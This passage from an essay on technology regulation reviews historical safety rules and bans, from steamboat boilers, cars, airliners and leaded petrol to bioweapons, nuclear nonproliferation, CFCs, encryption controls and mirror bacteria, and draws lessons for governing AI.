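| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

These averages, calculated from the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give, create a misleading impression that both laws succeeded, because travel was already becoming safer before 1838. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no detectable effect from the 1838 law, but they did find one from the 1852 law. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 that the earlier trend would have predicted. In 1860 the actual rate was again 2.2, but the predicted rate had fallen to 3.7. If that projection is right, much of what the 1852 law achieved was to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway, which still saved people who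 travelled in the meantime.

The trend came from better machinery and better practice. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The "doctor pump", which worked independently of the paddle wheels, fixed this. It spread shortly before 1852, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules.

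Rules on equipment can also go wrong. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how the Treasury introduced a controversial safety device, the Evans safety guard, under the 1852 law and met resistance from the engineers who had to run it. The deadliest explosion came later, in 1865, when the boilers of the *Sultana* burst while it was carrying several times its legal load of passengers, and more than a thousand people died. The 1852 law was in force but was not enforced that day, although Design World blames a lack of boiler standards.

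### Cars

Gates uses cars as his example, and the American record on them is long enough to test it. A car killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899. States soon adopted speed limits, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, but for decades they left car design mostly to manufacturers. Congress didn't pass a national vehicle safety law until 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, by which time more than a million Americans had died on the roads.

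National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, and 1.38 in 2023. That is a fall of 93 percent. Yet the number of deaths was 4,200 in 1913 and 44,762 in 2023. Both can be true because

deaths = deaths per mile × miles driven.

Americans drove 3,247 billion miles in 2023. At that year's rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to about 44,800 deaths. At the 1923 rate, the same driving would have killed about 606,000 people. The difference doesn't measure lives saved by regulation, since people would presumably have driven much less if driving had stayed that dangerous. Nobody had yet estimated mileage in 1913, so a comparison with that year has to use the number of vehicles. From 1913 to 2023, the number of vehicles grew more than two hundredfold and deaths per vehicle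 fell by 95 percent, so total deaths rose more than tenfold.

The death rate per mile measures how safe a given trip is, but judging a technology's total harm requires the number of deaths, or at least the number per person. Deaths per person have fallen much less than deaths per mile, from a peak of 30.8 per 100,000 people in 1937 to 13.4 in 2023, a drop of 56 percent. The rate per mile also rose 15 percent between 2019 and 2023.

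The traffic death rate has since fallen again. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, reports lower totals because it defines a traffic death more narrowly. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the 2025 toll at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

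The mileage series doesn't show how much of the long decline in the death rate came from rules on cars. Langlois and colleagues, for comparison with steamboats, reprint older figures of 18.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles for 1923–27 and 5.5 for 1967. The rate had fallen by 70 percent before the first federal standard, slightly faster per year than it has fallen since. Better roads, better medical care, more experienced drivers and the early rules on driving could all have contributed.

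NHTSA estimates the effect of a safety device by comparing the same car models just before and just after their makers fitted it, which holds much else constant (Kahane, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*). Using estimates of this kind, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) reports that safety equipment saved more than 860,000 American lives between 1968 and 2019, at a total cost of about $1 trillion. It credits federal standards with 552,174 of those lives, or 64 percent, and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. The agency's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, overstated the standards' effect by crediting them with all 860,000.

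The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) summarizes an earlier version of the estimate, in which seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved. Seat belts also show how a design rule can depend on a use rule. The federal government required belts in new cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, as ABC 17 News recounts. Although most American cars had had belts for well over a decade, fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983. By 2007 more than 80 percent did, and Simons and colleagues attribute much of the increase in lives saved over those years to greater belt use.

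Jensen reports a much higher estimate from Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, who credits federal and state policies with preventing 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015, almost ten times NHTSA's figure. Robertson includes policies on drivers, such as drunk-driving enforcement, that NHTSA leaves out, but the gap also reflects different guesses about what would have happened without the rules. Pressure also came from outside government. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own crash tests to push carmakers beyond the federal standards, much as Barbon's prices had favoured brick.

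Cars and motorcycles remain among the deadliest machines in everyday use worldwide. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts the number of road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million. The 21 percent in the title is the fall in deaths per person since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*, though people added more than a billion vehicles to the roads over the same period. More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding motorcycles, so seat belts and air bags would not have protected them. Deaths fell by 36 percent in WHO's European region over the decade to 2021 and rose by 17 percent in its African region. Stobbe's *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of fatal crashes now happen in poorer countries. People have known for decades how to make roads safer, but someone still has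 to enforce speed limits and build pavements.

### Airliners

Aviation has the best safety record of the four, and governments regulated it earliest in its commercial life. An aircraft first killed a passenger in 1908. The United States began to license pilots and certify aircraft under a 1926 law, when its airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers a year. The industry had asked for the rules because it thought nobody would buy tickets without them. Carrying passengers has required official permission ever since, and the authorities must approve the aircraft's design, the pilots and the airline.

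Many later aviation rules still came only after a crash. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers also began serious work on devices to warn pilots of a coming collision. In 1987 Congress required airlines to install them, after another midair collision killed 82 people near Los Angeles.

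Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures airline safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. According to MIT News' *Study*, that risk was 1 in 350,000 worldwide in 1968–1977, 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. It has halved about every ten years, and passengers were about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977. The figures exclude deaths from COVID-19 caught through air travel, which Barnett estimates separately. They also end before the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. Fortune (2025) cited them after that collision to reassure travellers.

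Barnett suggests that better technology, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators all helped, but he doesn't test these explanations. He found that in 2018–2022 the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries and roughly 1 in 2 million in the remaining countries, 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design probably explains little of that difference. Maintenance, training, airports and official oversight are more likely causes, although airlines in poorer countries also tend to fly older planes.

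Aviation safety seems to have depended less on liability than on learning from accidents and, increasingly, from near misses. For much of the twentieth century, a 1929 treaty capped what airlines owed for a passenger's death on an international flight, originally at about $8,300. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

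### Leaded petrol

People warned from the start that leaded petrol was dangerous, and they were right, but governments overrode them for half a century. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites unevenly and wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. The new fuel went on sale in 1923, and in October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales.

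The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust would slowly spread lead through the streets. A committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, but advised the government to keep studying it because harm might take longer to appear. The government largely left that work to the industry. Robert Kehoe dominated research on the subject for the next forty years, and his laboratory depended on money from the companies that made the additive.

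In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that industry had raised lead in people and the environment far above natural levels. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. It also required filling stations to sell unleaded fuel, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to control other pollutants. The agency cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

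Reducing the lead in petrol had a large and quick effect. Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount refiners added to petrol. James Pirkle and colleagues (1994) found a 78 percent fall by 1988–1991, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans. The delay in reducing lead did lasting damage. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as children.

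Governments reduced lead poisoning from gasoline by restricting the lead additive and then banning it. Rules on use could not have prevented the harm, because a careful driver emitted as much lead as a careless one. Liability could not easily have prevented it either, because no parent could have traced the lead in a child's blood to a particular driver or refinery, and the injury, a few lost points of IQ, was undetectable in any single child. The ban cost motorists little because refiners had other ways to prevent knocking.

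### Slow learning and mixed rules

| Technology | Early harm or warning | A main rule in response | Years between | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban fire | Fire of 1135 | Tiles or shingles only, 1245 | 110 | Ban on a material |
| Steamboat boilers | First deadly explosions, 1816 | Tests and licences, 1852 | 36 | Design rule and licence |
| Cars | Pedestrian death, 1899 | Federal vehicle standards, 1968 | 69 | Design rule |
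| Airliners | Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Collision warning devices, 1987 | 31 | Design rule |
| Leaded petrol | Worker deaths, 1924 | First federal limits, 1973 | 49 | Limit on a material, later a ban |

The dates involve some choice. Dating car regulation from the first speed limits would leave almost no delay, and dating aviation regulation from the licences of 1926 would make it look much faster. But it is hard to choose dates that make the learning look quick in the other three cases. The wait was more often for a disaster big enough to overcome the cost of acting, or the opposition of people who would have to pay, than for knowledge of the danger. Londoners knew that thatch burned, and Hamilton described the danger of leaded petrol before most Americans had bought any.

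Two of the cases suggest that people can learn with fewer deaths if they look for the danger before the next disaster. The Franklin Institute's researchers burst boilers on purpose and learned from the results, and pilots report near misses so that others can learn from them. But such evidence protects people only once someone acts on it, and with river steamboats that took far longer than the experiments.

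None of the main rules in the table works by making someone pay after harm occurs. The boiler law of 1838 came closest, and it is the one whose effect Langlois and colleagues could not detect. Outcome rules could still be useful, because liability and insurance operated alongside most of the other rules, and we can infer little from one weak law about what a well-enforced one would have done.

Advocates of the argument from fire can also fairly reply that many of the rules that worked specified a result and left the method to the maker. The 1852 law required a boiler to hold a certain pressure, and many American car standards limit what may happen to a dummy in a crash test. If a test result counts as an outcome, outcome rules did much better than the table implies. Advocates who adopt that reading strengthen their premise, but they also concede that such rules let a government keep a product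 off the market before it has hurt anyone.

The bans were narrow. London banned thatch but allowed other roofing materials, and the United States banned tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive, but not petrol itself. Thatchers and makers of tetraethyl lead saw a whole product banned, but nearly everyone else could carry on as before. The histories therefore support a presumption against banning broad technologies, but give little support to a rule against all bans.

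### How much the rules caused

Leaded petrol provides the best evidence that a rule reduced harm, because researchers could measure lead in petrol and in blood over the same months. The evidence on car equipment is also fairly strong, at least for what a seat belt does in a crash. For steamboats, Langlois and colleagues checked their result by repeating the analysis as if the law had passed in other years. They found no significant effect for dates before 1852 and a weaker effect for later dates than for the true one, as one would expect if the law mattered. But they had only 36 yearly observations, and the doctor pump arrived at nearly the same time. The histories of London's roofs and of airliners mostly show that rules and safety increased together, which would also happen if richer societies wanted more of both.

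A more basic limitation is that all five cases were included because people kept the technology for a long time. The list excludes technologies that people abandoned after their first disasters or that governments stopped before they spread, so it cannot show that keeping and regulating a technology is better than stopping it. It probably also makes regulation look more effective than it usually is, because technologies that nobody could make tolerably safe were less likely to survive. Survival is also a poor sign that keeping a technology was wise, since even leaded petrol lasted for 98 years.

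## Histories of technologies that were banned or held back

The fourth premise of the argument from fire is that bans on technologies either failed or did more harm than good. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against biological weapons for most of two decades, so that ban failed. Germany did close its nuclear power plants, but the closures probably killed more people than they saved. Testing the premise requires looking at technologies that people banned, abandoned or never built, which the histories of boilers, cars and airliners leave out.

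### Collections of cases

Researchers concerned about AI have collected many such cases, partly to answer the common view that nobody can stop a useful technology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, listed dozens of them for his 2022 essay *Paths Untaken*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempted treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas argues that restraint is more common than it looks, because histories pay much less attention to weapons that were never built.

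Maas's cases vary, and some help little in judging whether people can resist a technology they want and know how to build. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas warns that motives are hard to untangle, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should hold back AI.

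Grace (2022) used narrower criteria in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listing valuable technologies that seem to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes human cloning, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and a vaccine against strep A. American regulators barred human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine would not have saved all of them, and might not have worked, but the example shows how much harm caution can do.

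Grace's research group then tightened the definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harm that would fall on other people. It had investigated three by late 2023, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for what people gave up:

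- Geoengineering: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, in some countries: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic.

These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. AI Impacts' own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is vaguer about the vaccine trials, putting the benefit at many thousands of lives. It also raises a more serious doubt, that nobody knows who would have received the gains. A drug company would not have earned much more by finishing its COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner, so perhaps it was not very tempted to do so.

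*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American research organization RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. He concludes that governments can control physical things much more easily than knowledge or software, and that rules last longer when the people who must obey them agree on the danger.

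Genetic engineering supports Vermeer's point about agreement. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms feared that they might create a microbe that caused cancer, and they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. Researchers everywhere seem to have observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. A later call for restraint in editing the genes of human embryos failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. By then, Vermeer notes, far more people and money were involved, and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

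The histories of regulated technologies were biased toward technologies that survived. These collections have the opposite bias, because Maas and Grace looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where people gave in to temptation. So the collections can't be used to estimate how often bans succeed. They do show that people sometimes forgo valuable technologies, often without a treaty.

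### Biological weapons

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons program in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union, after opposing the idea, negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two countries deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, which puts the treaty somewhere between a rule on use and a ban on capability.

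At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

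Nobody outside Russia has seen the documents that would explain the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, points to the threats Soviet leaders perceived and how they made decisions about weapons. He also partly blames biologists. Their field had fallen far behind the West's, and they used its military promise to win support for genetic engineering. American intelligence may have made matters worse by using a double agent to spread a false story that the United States still had a secret program. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that the story changed anything.

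The West learned the program's scale from a defector in October 1989, about 18 years after the expansion began. British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times in little more than a year to close the program, without success. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Leitenberg says outsiders don't know whether it ever fully ended, because three military laboratories have stayed closed to foreign visitors.

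Few treaty violations have been worse. Even so, biological weapons have not become widespread in the way many people feared, as CBW Events, which follows the negotiations, points out. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the treaty. Germs are awkward weapons because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The Soviet bombs and spray tanks could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. Many governments may not have wanted such weapons, although the treaty also made wanting them disreputable.

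The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would expose trade secrets without catching cheats. A new round of talks was deadlocked over procedure at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that negotiators made some progress in August 2026 and had five more days of talks in December to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

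### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Enrichment plants usually spin uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, which require specialized parts, and inspectors and intelligence agencies have some chance of finding such a plant. The material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can control a technology.

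In the 1960s few experts expected this to be enough. President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, as Vermeer recounts. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight likely newcomers in a forecast described in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that ten more countries had the means and motive to follow, according to an excerpt of the same article on the history website Bunk.

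| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kennedy: 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s | Six to eight by 1980, depending on how one counts India and South Africa |
| McNamara: eight possible new nuclear states by 1973 | Two of the eight by 1973 (China and Israel), and four in the end |
| CIA: ten more candidates after 1974 | Three new nuclear states since then (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) |

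Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine. SIPRI (2026) estimates that those nine countries still had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

It is hard to say how much the nonproliferation regime has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could build a bomb and have not, so the difficulty of getting material cannot be the whole explanation. West Germany and Japan, both on McNamara's list, were protected by the United States and had much to lose by offending it. Inspections and export controls probably mattered more for countries that wanted a bomb but lacked the industry to make one.

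The forecasts may also have been wrong partly because governments acted on them. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that fear of proliferation led governments to attach conditions to civilian nuclear power. A country with a power program has more to lose from sanctions, and it attracts more attention, so others are more likely to notice a parallel weapons program. The American Atoms for Peace initiative of the 1950s probably sped up proliferation by spreading nuclear technology, but it also produced much of the system that later slowed proliferation.

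The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a capability ban for most of its members. It forbids them to make nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes such as digging a canal. It lets five older nuclear powers keep their weapons in return for a loose promise to negotiate disarmament. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan count decades of diplomacy and military confrontation among the burdens of enforcement. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over a nuclear program that no longer existed, and any full account of the burdens of nonproliferation would have to include some share of that war.

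### Ozone-destroying chemicals

A team led by Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s as safer refrigerants. They replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when its refrigerator leaked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up.

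The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production. Later amendments banned nearly all production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them comply. Some uses, such as asthma inhalers, were exempt until manufacturers had alternatives.

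Few companies made CFCs, and members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Substitutes made the ban much easier to accept, and the prospect of a ban had helped produce those substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986, when limits again looked likely.

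The ozone layer has begun to recover as a result. Susan Solomon and colleagues (2016) found that the Antarctic ozone hole, measured each September, had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) found from air samples that someone was violating the ban on CFC-11, because emissions of the chemical had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii could detect the violation without anyone inspecting a factory, whereas the Soviet weapons laboratories released nothing that a distant station could detect in this way.

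This ban is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise. It worked, and its cost was modest compared with the skin cancers it will prevent. Defenders of the argument from fire can point out that the ban covered a group of chemicals and let people keep their refrigerators, much as the ban on leaded petrol let them keep their cars. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

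### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it belonged almost entirely to governments. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without meeting to exchange a secret key. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. The government then classed encryption products as munitions. For about two decades, companies could export strong encryption only if they kept a spare key for the authorities or got a special exemption.

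In practice, much of the software that American companies exported used 40-bit keys. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, 40-bit keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a test message in three and a half hours by trying keys on about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, and the same machines would have needed far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

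Vermeer gives reasons why the controls collapsed. Banks, hospitals and online shops had come to need strong encryption, and foreign competitors sold it freely. A 1996 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Courts began to treat code as constitutionally protected speech. The government had also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, and protesters printed an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. By 2000 officials had removed most of the restrictions.

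The policy probably did slow the spread of strong encryption, but the people the agency most wanted to overhear could still get it. In terms of the earlier formula, the ban removed only a small share of the harm, h, and a large share of the benefit, b. It also left new harm behind, because designers had built the weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern websites into using it. This case fits the fourth premise better than any other here.

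### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government produced 1,253 of these booms over Oklahoma City in about six months to find out whether residents would get used to them. Roughly a quarter said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

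This rule restricted use, since anyone could still build a supersonic airliner, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until 2003. But the rule limited speed, when the harm came from noise. It would have applied equally to a supersonic aircraft that nobody could hear, so manufacturers had little reason to design one. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom on the ground. At the right altitude and speed, the atmosphere bends the shock wave upward before it reaches the ground.

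In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to replace it with limits on noise. The order set a mid-2027 deadline for the final rule on a permanent noise standard. A noise limit is an outcome rule, so governing the outcome looks better than the ban here. It is less clear how much the ban held back supersonic travel. Concorde burned so much fuel that only two airlines ever flew it regularly, and Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971, before the ban existed.

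### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each type. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against doing so unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

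The scientists feared that immune systems, which recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, would miss much of a mirror infection. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. A mirror bacterium that could live on nutrients with no handedness might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They thought that making one would take at least a decade and a lot of money. Some had been working toward mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal.

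They asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria, but wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly and they might make good drugs. It is hard to decide where research between these two should stop. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that a cell uses to build proteins. A mirror ribosome would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

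It is too early to call this restraint a success, because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. But these biologists raised the alarm unusually early, about ten years before the danger could exist. Londoners waited 110 years after a great fire for a firm rule on roofs. Restraint also requires little sacrifice at this stage, because no company sells mirror bacteria and no patient depends on them.

### What bans have cost

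In 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Germany shut 8 of its 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, uses hourly power plant records from the early years to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and gas plants replaced most of the lost electricity, along with imports from neighbouring countries.

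"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a higher total cost, about $12 billion. The number of deaths is roughly what one would expect from Markandya and Wilkinson's figures, in which coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity.

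The benefit of the ban was a lower risk of an accident. A United Nations forum estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have to prevent an accident of that size in Germany about every three and a half years to save as many lives as they took. Some other estimates for Chernobyl run as high as 60,000 deaths, in which case the closures would still have to prevent one every 55 years. This comparison leaves out evacuations and abandoned land, but Jarvis and his colleagues also concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the cost or likelihood of accidents could find the policy worthwhile. Supporters reply that the closures helped build political support for wind and solar power.

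The harm from bans and heavy restrictions can also grow over time. The price of a new technology often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the price by 20 percent, the price falls to 51 percent of its starting level after three doublings and 26 percent after six. A country that halts production after the third doubling loses both the technology at its current price and the cheaper version it would have had later. AI Impacts argues that something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and engineers lost chances to learn.

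For the same reason, the losses from a ban are hard to measure. Jarvis and his colleagues could estimate them for Germany because its reactors were already running. Nobody can do that with much confidence for a technology that people stopped before it was useful. The bans in this section may therefore have caused greater losses than anyone has measured, and they may also have prevented greater disasters.

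### Five features that help a ban hold

The cases differ in whether the technology has a chokepoint, how easily outsiders can see a violation, whether good substitutes exist, how much militaries want it, and how many people lose something useful when it is restricted.

| Case | Chokepoint | Visibility | Substitutes | Military value | Benefits lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | Low | Other weapons | Disputed | Few | One enormous violation, little spread |
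| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Fairly high | An ally's protection, for some | Very high | Few, since power stayed legal | Nine nuclear states |
| CFCs | A few producers | High | Good, after some years | Low | Few | Ban held, ozone recovering |
| Strong encryption exports | None | Low | None as good | High | Many | Controls collapsed |
| Supersonic flight over land | A few manufacturers | Very high | Slower jets | Low for civil aircraft | Few | Ban held for 50 years, noise limits to replace it |
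| German nuclear power | A few plants | Very high | Mostly coal and gas at first | Low | Many | Ban held at a high cost in lives |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps special ingredients | Low | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Unknown | Few so far | Too early to judge |

These features correspond to parts of the earlier formula. A chokepoint and good visibility raise the share of harm that a ban removes. Military value lowers that share because whoever cheats gains an advantage, as von Neumann warned in 1955. Substitutes and the breadth of lost benefits determine how much good the ban destroys. The German case shows that a ban on something large, visible and easy to control can be simple to enforce and still be a mistake.

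No single feature determines whether a technology can be held back. Biological weapons have no chokepoint and are easy to hide, yet few countries have them. Nuclear weapons have enormous military value but spread far more slowly than experts predicted. Nearly every feature made encryption hard to restrict. Treating each feature as either present or absent gives 32 combinations, and seven cases cannot show which features matter. The ratings also come from people who know how each case ended. In 1980, for example, DuPont was not looking hard for CFC substitutes, though in hindsight it is easy to assume that good ones were always available.

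This record contradicts the strong form of the argument from fire, which rules out every capability ban. Non-proliferation has worked imperfectly for more than half a century, and the ban on CFCs has worked well. The weak form, a presumption against bans, is better supported by the cases of encryption, German nuclear power and supersonic flight. For supersonic flight, a more precise rule could have dealt with the same harm.

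What counts as success also depends on how much harm one failure can do. Nine nuclear states is a good result compared with 25. But for something that can copy itself, such as a mirror bacterium, stopping all but one of the people who try to make one might achieve almost nothing. AI Impacts likewise argues that if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a regime as successful as the one for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

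### Whether the nuclear case fits AI

People who want international limits on AI, up to a ban on superintelligence, often cite nuclear weapons because no other case combines so much danger and military value with decades of partly successful limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of their proposals treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, and American export controls on chips rest on a similar idea.

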